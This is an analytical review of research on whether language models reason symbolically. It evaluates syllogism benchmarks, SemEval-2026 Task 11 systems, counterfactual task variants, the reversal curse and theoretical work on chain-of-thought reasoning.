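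*A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the nine disputed forms to test which logic language models follow. Its 9,600 syllogisms are in English and Chinese, and half are about subjects that do not exist. GPT-5 agreed with modern logic every time, accepting the 15 undisputed forms and rejecting the nine disputed ones in both languages and for real and imaginary subjects. OpenAI's earlier model o3 agreed with modern logic at least 99.5% of the time. These results are good evidence that a model can apply one standard of validity regardless of content.

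Not every advanced model did so. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview accepted 63% of the English arguments about things that exist, almost exactly the share that is valid in modern logic, but 98% of those about things that do not exist. One would expect the reverse, because the traditional assumption that the subjects exist is false only for the imaginary ones. Whatever the cause, the model accepted or rejected the same form of argument depending on what it was about.

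Zang and colleagues conclude that models shift from traditional to modern logic as their size increases, and that training them to reason at length accelerates this shift. Qwen3 8B, for instance, agreed with modern logic on 70% of the English arguments about real subjects, compared with 98% for its reasoning version. Asking a model to think step by step had a smaller effect, and most Llama and Gemma models stayed close to the traditional answers at every size.

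The claim that small models follow traditional logic is less well supported, because all 24 forms in the test are valid in traditional logic, while only 15 are valid in modern logic. A model that answered "valid" to everything would score 100% by the traditional standard and 62.5% by the modern one. The smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, got exactly these scores in English, so it may have followed no logic at all. Agreement with modern logic is more informative, because it requires a model to distinguish the 15 valid forms from the other nine.

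### SemEval-2026 Task 11

SemEval, a long-running series of competitions for language-processing systems, included a task on content effects in 2026. In the main English subtask, a system had to decide whether a syllogism was valid, regardless of how plausible its content was. The organisers supplied 960 examples for training and 191 for the final test. The wording was more varied than in most experiments, with sentences such as "Not all canines are aquatic creatures known as fish".

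The best result came from Fu, He and colleagues (2026), who used fixed text patterns and a language model to extract each syllogism's form, then judged validity by looking the form up in a table of the 24 valid ones. They report a perfect score of 100. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a similar strategy, which rewrites arguments in a standard form before a fixed program analyses them. In this kind of system, a language model can do important work by finding the quantifiers and terms in unfamiliar sentences, but the rule for judging validity is outside the network.

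Language models can make mistakes when they extract an argument's form. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, had language models translate the arguments for Z3, a program that checks logical formulas. This combination correctly judged 98% of the invalid training arguments but only 52% of the valid ones. In one case, a model probably translated "There are no humans that are not made of glass" as "no humans are made of glass". Such a mistake usually makes a valid argument invalid but seldom makes an invalid one valid.

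Akinfaderin and Diallo did better by taking a majority vote of five combinations of models and prompts and using Z3 only when the vote was three to two. In cross-validation on the training examples, adding Z3 raised accuracy from 93.4% to 94.3%. They also found an exception to the benefit of written reasoning, since adding it to the worked examples in a prompt for Llama 4 Maverick raised the content effect from 3.8 to 10.1 points on the competition's scale.

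Training on suitable examples can also make models more accurate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on arguments that used abstract placeholders instead of real things, and it reached 96.3%. Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned a model with fewer than a billion weights, which reached 93.2% but still had a content effect of 9.6 points. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that Qwen3 4B without fine-tuning had limited ability and a high content effect, but was useful for translating arguments into formulas for a logic program.

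The competition's ranking is a poor guide to how much better one system is than another. According to Akinfaderin and Diallo, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + \text{content effect})}$$

with both quantities in percentage points. A perfect system scores 100. If the 191 test items fall into four groups of about equal size, a single mistake gives an accuracy of 99.5%, a content effect of about 1 and a score of only 58. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* likewise warns that the score can penalise accurate systems with little bias too heavily.

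The competition also defines the content effect differently from Bertolazzi and colleagues. Half of the competition's measure is the gap in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments. The system that relied on Z3 alone had a content effect of 26 points because it rejected so many valid arguments, although its accuracy was almost the same for believable and unbelievable ones. A high content effect therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a system confuses truth with validity.

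### Is symbolic reasoning out of reach for trained models?

*Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (Dong, Jamnik and Liò, 2026) argues that no amount of training data can produce truly logical reasoning. By its standard, a system must recognise every valid syllogism and construct a counterexample to every invalid one, including on inputs unlike its training data.

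They tested GPT-5 on all 256 forms. For each, the model had to decide whether the premises and the conclusion could all be true together, and to explain its decision. They repeated the test with four kinds of terms:

| Terms | Correct decisions | Correct decisions with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 99.6% | 16 |
| Compounds such as "City_Socrates" | 99.6% | 21 |
| Single letters | 98.0% | 15 |
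| Long random strings | 100.0% | 25 |

GPT-5's accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a system that called every argument's statements consistent would be right 90.6% of the time. The statements cannot all be true together in only 24 of the 256 forms, those where the premises imply the opposite of the conclusion. GPT-5 still had to identify nearly all of these 24 to make at most five mistakes.

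The results show little sign of a content effect, since GPT-5 made no mistakes with random strings and only one with ordinary words. They also suggest that GPT-5 can follow either convention about existence. Nine of the 24 exceptions disappear under modern logic, so a model that followed modern logic in this test would have made at least nine mistakes by the traditional standard that Dong and colleagues use. In Zang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 always followed modern logic. The wording of the prompts may explain the difference.

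The wrong explanations are the stronger evidence for Dong and colleagues' position. Between 6% and 10% of GPT-5's decisions were correct but came with a faulty justification, and Dong and colleagues do not count these as logical reasoning. Requiring a correct justification is reasonable for a system whose users rely on its proofs. But faulty justifications are weaker evidence of how GPT-5 reached its decisions, because a written explanation can differ from the process that produced the answer. For example, all seven of GPT-5's wrong decisions came with a correct explanation.

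Dong and colleagues also argue mathematically that a transformer cannot represent every valid syllogism as valid. If there are any A's, "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply both "all A are C" and "some A are C". But softmax probabilities add up to one, so a model that completes "Therefore, … A are C" cannot give both "all" and "some" a probability of 100%. They conclude that it cannot represent both arguments as valid.

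In this argument, Dong and colleagues confuse the probability of writing a word with the probability that a statement is true. A model might complete the sentence with "all" 70% of the time and "some" 30% of the time, and both completions would be valid. If someone asks about each conclusion separately, the model computes a new distribution for each question and can give "valid" a probability of 99% both times. A symbolic program that prints one conclusion at a time also has to choose which to print first. Dong and colleagues also base the argument on the softmax inside attention, which distributes weight over positions in the text, not over possible conclusions. Softmax never gives any word a probability of exactly one, but this does not matter if the software always picks the most likely word.

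They further claim that learning ends once a system reaches 100% accuracy, so it can never progress from correct answers to correct reasoning. But language models are mainly trained to maximise the probability of the right token, not accuracy. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, its accuracy is already perfect, but its loss is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$ and gradient descent continues to change the weights. Grokking also shows that networks can keep learning long after they fit their training examples, and some of Li and Webb's networks switched to a role-based mechanism when they were already accurate on new prompts.

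The claim is more plausible for later training that rewards only final answers. If every answer earns the full reward, the reward provides no signal for improving the model's explanations, though developers could also reward correct explanations. In any case, GPT-5's perfect score on 256 test questions cannot have ended its learning, because its weights did not change during the test.

Dong and colleagues also claim that chain of thought does not help with single-step reasoning such as syllogisms. But Bertolazzi and colleagues found that all ten of their models became more accurate when they reasoned in writing.

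The remaining evidence comes from Euler Net, an image network that reads premises as pairs of coloured circles. Its accuracy fell from 99.8% on its original test to 56% when Dong and colleagues placed the circles at random. After 19 rounds of training on its own mistakes, it reached 97.8%, but the retrained network scored 76% on WordNet premises converted into circles. It sometimes treated half circles as whole ones, and whenever the researchers added one kind of odd input to its training, other kinds remained uncovered.

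These failures illustrate how a high test score can depend on the range of the test, but they do not support a conclusion about all trained systems. Mistaking a half circle for a whole one is an error of perception, and a symbolic program would make the same mistake if it received its premises from the same image network. A function fitted by gradient descent can also behave exactly, since the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed learned an exact rule for addition.

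## Tests with altered problems: what behaviour reveals

Researchers can test how a model handles syllogisms by changing the nouns and keeping the form. The same method works for arithmetic, planning, music and chess. Researchers change a problem's wording or one of its usual assumptions, keep the procedure that solves it, and compare the model's accuracy on the two versions. They need only the model's answers, so they can also test commercial models whose weights are secret.

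### Addition in base 9

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) discusses the sum 27 + 62, which is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. The column method is the same in both bases, except that in base 9 one carries at nine instead of ten. Seven plus two makes nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so one again writes 0 and carries 1. A model with a general method for addition, in which the base is a variable, should do about equally well in either base.

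The example comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2 on 11 tasks altered in this way. In one task, the models judged whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places. In another, they worked with a version of Python that counts list items from 1 instead of 0. The models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the ordinary ones. In some of the arithmetic tests, accuracy dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero. When GPT-3.5 wrote programs to draw objects upside down or rotated, the share of valid programs fell from 99% to between 62% and 75%.

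A model might fail such a test only because it ignored or misunderstood the new condition. To check for this, Wu and colleagues also asked easier questions, such as which number follows a given number in base 9 (20 follows 18, for example). GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so misunderstanding does not explain most of its drop in accuracy.

The differences between bases are more informative than the overall drop. All four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are rare but closer to 10. Their accuracy followed how often people write in each base. A general rule for addition should work equally well in all of them, and extrapolation from base 10 by similarity should work best in bases 9 and 11. In the guitar task, by contrast, GPT-4 generally did worse the further a tuning was from the standard one, although it did best on drop-D,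 a popular alternative.

GPT-4's accuracy also declined much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases as the numbers grew from two digits to four. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation, but there are tens of millions of pairs of four-digit numbers, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised every sum. It may have learned a procedure that only works in base 10. Lindsey and colleagues found something like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where one path gets the last digit of a sum from the last digits of the two numbers. This path works whatever the other digits are, but it can give the wrong digit in another base. Failure in base 9 is therefore evidence against a rule that works in any base, but not against a rule specific to base 10.

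Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they suggest that people might also do worse on unfamiliar versions when time is short, and could succeed given enough time to reason and revise. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples reduced its drop in accuracy, but the drop remained substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16.

Newer models show a similar weakness on harder problems. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models that reason in writing, with 1.5 to 120 billion weights, on addition and multiplication in bases 7 and 10. Given 32 attempts per problem, every model solved every base 10 addition problem at least once, even with ten-digit numbers. Base 7 multiplication was the hardest of the four tasks, and on average the models failed 40% of its problems in all 32 attempts. Numbers with the same number of digits are smaller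 in base 7 than in base 10, so their size does not explain the difficulty. However, the models could write only about 10,000 tokens per attempt and used an average of 7,391 on base 7 multiplication, so some attempts probably reached the limit before finishing.

The repeated attempts also show that a model can have a method and still score low. The smallest model solved only 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on its first attempt, but 98% within 32 attempts. Such sums have almost 600 possible values, so 32 random guesses would succeed about 5% of the time. The model could apparently carry out the procedure but usually made a mistake. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the 2023 tests or include the strongest commercial models, so their results show only that the gap persists in some open reasoning models.

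### Renamed blocks and reworded sums

Some planning tests change the wording of problems more radically. In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, a solver has to rearrange stacks of coloured blocks using a few permitted actions. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same structure but consistently replaces terms such as "blue block" with unrelated words or codes. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues describe experiments by Valmeekam and others in which GPT-4 solved at most 35.6% of the ordinary problems. It solved none of the Mystery problems without an example and 2% with one. People without special training solved 78% of the ordinary problems.

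Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had no mastery of planning that it could apply to new items. This fits their account of context-directed extrapolation, since the new words would not direct the model to what it had learned about stacking blocks. But their human score is for the ordinary version, and people might also find the problems much harder if familiar words had unrelated new meanings. In 2024, Valmeekam and others reported that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved nearly all of the ordinary problems and about half of the Mystery ones, which GPT-4 had almost completely failed to solve. The gap had become smaller, but a model that used only the structure of the problems would have had no gap.

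*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) made smaller changes to school-level word problems by turning them into templates and filling in new names and numbers. All the models tested became less accurate when only the numbers changed. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer reduced accuracy by up to 65%. The drop with new numbers is weaker evidence against symbolic deduction, because some numbers make a calculation harder even for a system that follows the right steps. An irrelevant clause adds no calculation, so a model that uses it has misjudged which quantities matter.

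*Executable Counterfactuals*, a later paper, used similar word problems to test a different kind of inference instead of repeating this test. It argues that switching to base 9 only sets a condition, whereas a true counterfactual question also requires the solver to infer something hidden from what actually happened. For example, a shop charges £3 per book plus an unknown delivery fee, and Tom paid £17 for four books. To work out what he would have paid for six, the solver has to infer the £5 fee before calculating £23. GPT-4o's accuracy was 93.1% on problems that only changed a condition but 68.6% on those that also required this inference. A version of Qwen 32B trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 scored 75.3% and 60.7% respectively. Since the counterfactual problems need an extra step, the lower scores on them are not evidence that the models relied on surface features, nor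 do they show whether current reasoning models still lose accuracy on *GSM-Symbolic* itself.

### Riddles without a trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) reversed the method, keeping a problem's surface but changing what it requires. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The explanation is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the explanation is simply that Monday comes after Sunday. A system that responds to the familiar wording should still mention the horse.

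The researchers made 30 such pairs and tested each of nine models ten times on every item. They also gave 100 adults three riddles and three altered versions each. The models averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions, while people scored 50.5% and 80.5%. Of the models' errors on the altered versions, 90.8% came from looking for a trick.

To measure memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. Six of the nine models had these results:

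| | Riddles recalled almost word for word | Accuracy on riddles | Accuracy on altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that memory of the original interfered. But memory alone did not determine the outcome, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same number of riddles, yet their scores on the altered versions differed by more than 50 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly ever looked for a trick where there was none.

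The models tested by Fascendini and colleagues gave inventive answers to 82.7% of the riddles but only 49.7% of the altered versions. Because the two look almost the same, some of the difference must have come from the content of the questions. Fascendini and colleagues therefore go too far, even for the average model, when they conclude that models do not evaluate a problem's content to decide whether it needs an inventive answer.

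The comparison with people is also uneven. Each person saw a mix of riddles and altered versions and could notice that some questions were straightforward, while a model saw each question in a separate conversation. Many altered versions still ended with "How is this possible?", which normally implies that something needs explaining. The models had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation, and the researchers report that none used an extended reasoning mode, so the results concern quick answers.

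### Learning rules as people do

People also make logical errors, which is a problem for treating every such error as evidence against symbolic reasoning. One way round this is to ask which kind of system makes the same mistakes as people. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, used an experiment in which people learn an invented adjective such as "wudsy". They see small sets of shapes in different sizes and colours, guess which ones are wudsy, and then learn the right answers. The hidden rule might be "blue or small, but not both" or "the same colour as another object". Of the 112 rules, 34 needed only "and", "or" and "not", while the others also needed quantifiers or comparisons between objects.

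The symbolic model is a program that builds candidate rules from a library of logical operators and uses probability to find the rules that best fit the examples. It had previously been the best model of how people learn in this task. The language models received the shapes as text and had no built-in operators for the task. Towards the end of the 34 simpler rules, GPT-4 labelled 98.7% of objects correctly, compared with 93.2% for people. On the other 78, it scored 73.7% and people scored 79.2%.

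When Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its rules, its labels agreed with the stated rule about 96% of the time. But its final rule was equivalent to the true one for only 44% of the simpler rules, compared with 82% for the symbolic program. GPT-4 never found an equivalent rule for the more complex ones they checked. When the true rule was "the same colour as another object", it proposed a long list that began with large circles and medium triangles. That list resembles extrapolation from examples, even though GPT-4 expressed it with logical words. It also shows how a model can score well with a poor rule, because a list of past cases can label many new ones correctly.

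To compare the learning curves, Loo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 7B, a small Google model, on people's answers. It then accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers to new sets of objects and fitted them significantly better than the symbolic program did. When they fine-tuned Gemma on the correct labels instead, it became more accurate at the task but accounted for only 57.6% of the variation.

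The fine-tuned model matched people equally well on 20 rules left out of the fine-tuning, as long as it had seen the same operators in other rules. Fine-tuning brought almost no benefit on rules that used a new concept, namely which shape had the majority or minority colour. The model also stayed near chance on "the same colour as another object", which both people and the symbolic program learned.

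In this task, a language model matches people's answers better than the symbolic program does, although the program is better at learning logical rules. The first finding needs some caution because fine-tuning changed about 2% of a very large number of weights, which gives Gemma much more freedom to fit human answers than the program had. It still weakens the argument that human-like rule learning requires built-in symbols, but it does not show that Gemma lacks symbols, since training could have produced operators of its own. Loo and colleagues say their experiments cannot determine whether the model differs from the program in its operators, in how it chooses between rules, or in both.

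### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

All these tests put the relevant information in the prompt. Models behave very differently when they have to reason from facts they learned in training. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and others found that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and named this the reversal curse. Evans (2023), one of the researchers, gives the example of Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, in the talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*. A model can easily name Pfeiffer's son if the prompt says who Cruise's mother is, but not if it learned the fact during training and only in that order.

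To control what the models had read, the researchers invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. After fine-tuning, the models could say who Barrington was. But when asked who directed the film, they gave her name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. This was true of models with 330 million to 175 billion weights, and neither longer training nor different subject matter helped.

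Reversing a fact takes the same logical step whether the fact came from the prompt or from training. A system that stored the relation between director and film as a symbolic fact, and could apply a rule for reversing it, should do so equally well in both cases. The failure to reverse facts learned in training suggests that training stored a way to get from the name to the film but not from the film to the name. When the fact is in the prompt, attention can find either item and copy the other. But one-way storage is also common in symbolic programs, much as a telephone directory sorted by name makes it easy to find a number and hard to find whose number it is. The reversal curse is therefore strong evidence about how models store facts but weaker evidence about whether they can apply rules.

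Evans also describes cases of models combining stored facts. His group trained models on documents stating that an invented company, Latent AI, makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and that Pangolin answers in German. The models then had to respond as Latent AI's chatbot without any reminder of these facts. They succeeded more often than chance, but only when training included hundreds of paraphrases, and they did much better when they needed just one fact.

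Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li asked GPT-4 which of two famous people was born first. Its answers were barely better than chance when all the birth years fell within a single decade, but 71% accurate when they ranged from 1900 to 1950. GPT-4 could recall the dates, and a rule for comparing two numbers works as well for 1903 and 1904 as for 1903 and 1949. The pattern fits a comparison of approximate positions on a scale, which the geometric account predicts.

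Later work has given more encouraging results for inference from stored facts. Wang and colleagues' small network compared ages, and Claude 3.5 Haiku made the step from Dallas to Austin, though neither case involves reversing a fact.

### Gains on new tasks

Scores on unfamiliar tasks have recently risen much faster than these failures might suggest. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive, game-like environments whose rules a player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the full version in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. In September, the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The same model scored 99.9% on another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Much of the remaining failure on the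 Standard harness therefore seems to have come from difficulty keeping track of information, not from an inability to find the rules.

The gains rule out the claim that models can handle only tasks they have seen many times, but they do not favour either account of how models infer. A model could do well by forming explicit rules and testing them, or by extrapolating from a very wide range of games and puzzles. The foundation published a preview with playable games in July 2025, so developers also had more than a year to train models on similar games, and they rarely disclose their training data. ARC-AGI-3 has no familiar version of each game to compare with the unfamiliar one, so a high score cannot show how much a model depends on familiarity.

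Altered problems allow that comparison, and a drop in accuracy is evidence that the model isn't using a rule that ignores content. But people's scores also dropped when a riddle needed an unusual reading, and we don't conclude from this that people have no rules. If accuracy does not drop, the model may have a general rule, or it may have trained on the altered version too, which could easily happen once a test such as base 9 addition becomes well known.

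## Chain of thought: inference carried out in written steps

A chain of thought turns part of a model's internal state into tokens that the model then reads as input, so a long inference becomes a series of short predictions. For example, a model connecting "labradors" to "vertebrates" can write "all labradors are canines" and use that statement as a premise for the next step. Writing out the steps removes the limit imposed by a fixed number of layers. In the syllogism experiments, it also usually reduced the influence of plausibility on the models' answers.

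Writing out each step also rounds off small errors. Software that always picks the most likely token writes "canines" whether the model gave that word a probability of 0.6 or 0.99. In Smolensky's tables, by contrast, the interference between overlapping roles stays in the vector. But a wrong word becomes input to the next step just as a right one does. A written chain therefore looks like a symbolic derivation whatever happens inside the network, and the two accounts differ on how the model chooses each step.

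### Learning steps instead of whole sequences

Nadgir and colleagues begin their argument with the shortage of training data. They cite a finding that a model trained on $D$ tokens can reliably learn dependencies only among about $\sqrt{D}$ neighbouring tokens. To learn whole chains of thought 100,000 tokens long, a model would need about 10 billion tokens of text relevant to that task. It would need far less if it only had to learn the individual steps.

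The saving can be large even in a small graph, such as one with six layers of ten nodes each and an arrow (an edge) from every node to every node in the next layer. A node is a stage in the reasoning, an edge is a permitted step, and a path from the first layer to the last is a complete chain of thought. This graph has $5 \times 100 = 500$ edges and $10^6 = 1{,}000{,}000$ paths.

A model that memorised complete paths would have to see all million, whereas one that learned the edges could manage with 100 well-chosen paths, since each path contains five edges. If the paths are chosen at random, each has a 1% chance of containing any particular edge, so after 500 paths the chance that an edge is still missing is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. The model will then have seen all five edges of about 97% of all paths, despite having seen at most 0.05% of the complete paths.

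This works only if the permitted steps depend on the current node alone. If they also depended on the previous node, the model would have to learn 4,000 three-node sequences. If they depended on everything since the start, it would have to learn a tree with more than a million branches. Nadgir and colleagues describe this range as a spectrum from step-by-step reasoning to pattern recognition.

For text, Nadgir and colleagues use a de Bruijn graph. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a context of $c$ tokens, every possible sequence of $c$ tokens is a node, and each edge adds a token and drops the oldest one. If $c = 4$ and the context is 0110, writing 1 leads to 1101. They put the nodes in an order, keep only the edges that lead forward, and choose some nodes as starts and others as answers, so that every path ends.

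Their first theorem applies to any such graph without loops. If training examples are paths drawn uniformly at random, the expected number needed before a share $1 - \epsilon$ of all paths consists of known edges satisfies

$$P_\epsilon \le \frac{|E|}{\epsilon}$$

where $|E|$ is the number of edges. Rare edges take a long time to appear, but few paths need them, and these two effects cancel in the proof. For the layered graph and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the bound is 10,000 paths, while the calculation above suggests that about 460 are enough.

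The second theorem states that, for a suitable ordering of the nodes, the graph has few edges and very many paths:

$$|E| \le \frac{V^c(V+1)}{2}, \qquad P_{\text{tot}} \ge \sum_{t=0}^{V-2m} \binom{V-2m}{t}^{c}$$

Here $m$ is a whole number that limits the number of starts and answers. With $V = 20$, $c = 2$ and $m = 2$, which allows two of each, there are at most 4,200 edges and at least 601 million paths.

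The third theorem compares the length $L_{\text{cover}}$ up to which paths must go to include every edge with the length $L_{\text{max}}$ of the longest path:

$$L_{\text{cover}} \le 2c + 1, \qquad L_{\text{max}} \ge c\,(V - 2m + 1)$$

In the same example, training paths of up to five steps contain every edge, although the longest path has at least 34 steps. This is because $c$ new tokens replace the entire context, so every edge is only a few steps from a start and an answer.

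The theorems count edges but do not show that a network will learn them, so Nadgir and colleagues trained small transformers, with about 800,000 weights, on paths from such graphs with randomly ordered nodes. The number of examples needed grew in proportion to the number of edges, at roughly seven per edge. Some models were trained on only one path in $10^{11}$, yet they gave more than 95% of the paths more than a tenth of the probability each would have if all paths were equally likely, which is a lenient standard.

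The transformers did not exploit the structure hidden beneath the tokens. Nadgir and colleagues divided each path into blocks and renamed the tokens in each block using a different fixed code. A learner that worked out the codes could have used each edge of the original graph in every block. Instead, the number of examples the transformers needed grew with the number of edges in the recoded text, where one original edge could appear under several names. Wang and colleagues' network had a similar limitation when it needed a separate copy of a fact in its upper layers.

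A list of the 500 edges would solve the layered graph without any variables, but it would not supply steps outside the list. A rule such as Barbara (all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C) also supplies steps about nouns that never appeared in training. This difference matters for real text because even a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows $10^{210}$ possible contexts of 70 words, so a language model cannot have seen most of the edges it needs. It must generalise from one context to another within a single step, and the theorems do not cover how it does this.

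### Writing down the current state

A chain of thought has a short effective context if the model regularly writes down everything it needs in order to continue. Nadgir and colleagues call this the state. To vary how often it appears, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on 50,000 equations such as

$$-4(2x + 13) + 10 = -122$$

One version showed the new equation after every operation: subtracting 10 gives $-4(2x+13) = -132$, dividing by −4 gives $2x + 13 = 33$, and so on to $x = 10$. Another listed the operations without intermediate equations. Others showed the equation after every two to seven operations.

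The version that wrote every equation solved 97.3% of new problems. The version that wrote none solved 58.7%, hardly more than a model trained to answer without any reasoning (56.4%), so the operations it wrote were nearly useless. Longer training texts do not explain the first version's advantage, since its result was almost the same when it was trained on only 24,536 examples to equalise the number of tokens. Its accuracy also stayed fairly stable on problems with up to 12 operations, the maximum in training, and fell clearly only on longer ones.

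Nadgir and colleagues then interfered with the reasoning. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's next operation with a random one, such as dividing both sides by 5. This does not change the solution, but the model has to work from a different equation. The results on 1,000 test problems were:

| Intermediate equations | Chance of a random operation at each step | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with at least one random operation |
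|---|---|---|---|
| After every operation | 20% | 333 | 26.4% |
| After every operation | 30% | 190 | 34.2% |
| Never | 20% | 473 | 65.3% |
| Never | 30% | 428 | 79.4% |

At the 20% level, the version that wrote every equation overcame an interruption in about 88 problems, compared with about 309 for the version that wrote none. Nadgir and colleagues recommend writing the state at moderate intervals to balance accuracy against robustness. However, the version that wrote no equations is robust largely because its answers depend so little on its steps. The comparison also disadvantages the version that wrote every equation, because it has to write out the equation that results from each random operation. Dividing by 5 can produce the kind of awkward fractions that the training problems were designed to avoid, so some failures may come from unfamiliar arithmetic.

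A second task used stories in which people move objects while others are out of the room. Models had to answer questions such as where Nicholas would look for a harmonica that Julia had moved after he left. Models that restated each event and then listed where everything was and what everyone believed answered 86.6% of questions correctly. Models that restated each event and described only the change it made scored 43.8%, and their reasoning was about three-quarters as long as the first group's. A third group wrote only the key sentences, typically 38 tokens in all, and scored 69.4%. These short traces also kept a small amount of state, because they updated the current answer after each key sentence.

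### How much recent text larger models need

Ordinary chains of thought do not mark their states so clearly. To find out whether they still have a short effective context, Nadgir and colleagues restricted the attention of two pretrained models, Qwen3 14B and 32B, to the question and the most recent tokens of their own reasoning. They used 192 problems from each of three benchmarks and looked for the smallest window at which a model kept 75% of its normal accuracy:

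| Benchmark | Window for 14B | Window for 32B | Length of correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70 tokens | 40 tokens | over 992 tokens |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 400 tokens | 400 tokens | over 4,027 tokens |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 900 tokens | 600 tokens | over 6,054 tokens |

When the 14B model could attend to the same number of earlier tokens chosen at random, it kept only 0%, 2% and 27% of its accuracy. Recent text is much more useful than scattered tokens, but scattered tokens are a weak control because they barely form sentences. A continuous passage from earlier in the reasoning would be a fairer comparison.

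A model with restricted attention can also still use older text indirectly. The activations of a token inside the window can contain information from tokens that have since dropped out, because attention in the previous layer could still reach them. Each layer can extend the model's reach by up to one window, so dozens of layers could cover much of the reasoning. Deleting the old text and recomputing the activations would prevent this. The result does show that these models rarely need to attend directly to distant text, which fits step-by-step reasoning, but it does not show how they carry out each step.

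### Chains of thought that fail outside their training

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, reach a much more negative conclusion. They trained models to apply two operations to strings of letters. F1 shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY, and F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. To apply F1 and then F2 to APPL, the model had to write the intermediate string NCCY and the remaining operation, F2, before giving the answer, CCYN.

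The models were right every time on pairs of operations they had seen in training. After training on F1–F2, F2–F1 and F2–F2, they were right on F1–F1 only 0.01% of the time. They always wrote the correct intermediate string for F1–F1 but then continued as if the second operation were F2. After training on F1–F2 alone, they always answered F2–F1 correctly, because the two operations give the same result in either order, but their intermediate string was wrong. When Zhao and colleagues replaced F1 with reversing the string, which gives a different result depending on whether it comes before or after F2, the models no longer gave the right answers.

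Changes in length and format had similar effects. Models trained only on four-letter strings got every three-letter and five-letter string wrong, often adding or dropping letters to make four. Models trained on a mixture of one, two and three operations did best on the numbers of operations that were common in training. Randomly inserting, deleting or replacing parts of the question also lowered accuracy, but this test is less informative because even a perfect program cannot recover the answer to the original question if a letter is missing.

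Zhao and colleagues conclude that what looks like structured reasoning can be a mirage, produced by patterns the model memorised or interpolated. They support this with a theorem that the error on new data is at most the training error plus a term that grows with the difference between the training and new distributions. But an upper bound on error does not show that the model will fail. For combinations that never occur in training, the difference is at its maximum and the bound exceeds the largest possible error, so it rules out no level of error.

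The failure on F1–F1 is more interesting than the theorem. After the first step, the model has written NCCY and still has to apply F1. F2 turns YNCC into NCCY, so a training example that applied F2 and then F1 to YNCC would have put the model in the same situation. A model that relied only on its last written step could then continue correctly. The models must have used the original question as well, so this is pattern recognition in Nadgir and colleagues' sense. The failure is also a problem for their account, because the written state contained everything needed and the models still did not rely on it alone.

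Small models trained from scratch on letter strings may not represent large language models, but Zhao and colleagues also trained models of up to three billion weights and fine-tuned two pretrained ones, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B. On new combinations of familiar operations, the pretrained models were right 8.52% and 0.01% of the time, respectively. After training on problems with exactly two operations, they solved all problems of that length but almost none with one or three operations. Small size alone therefore doesn't explain the failures, at least up to 14 billion weights. But the pretrained models learned what F1 and F2 mean from the same narrow examples, so the test measures what that training taught them rather than how they reason about operations they already understand.

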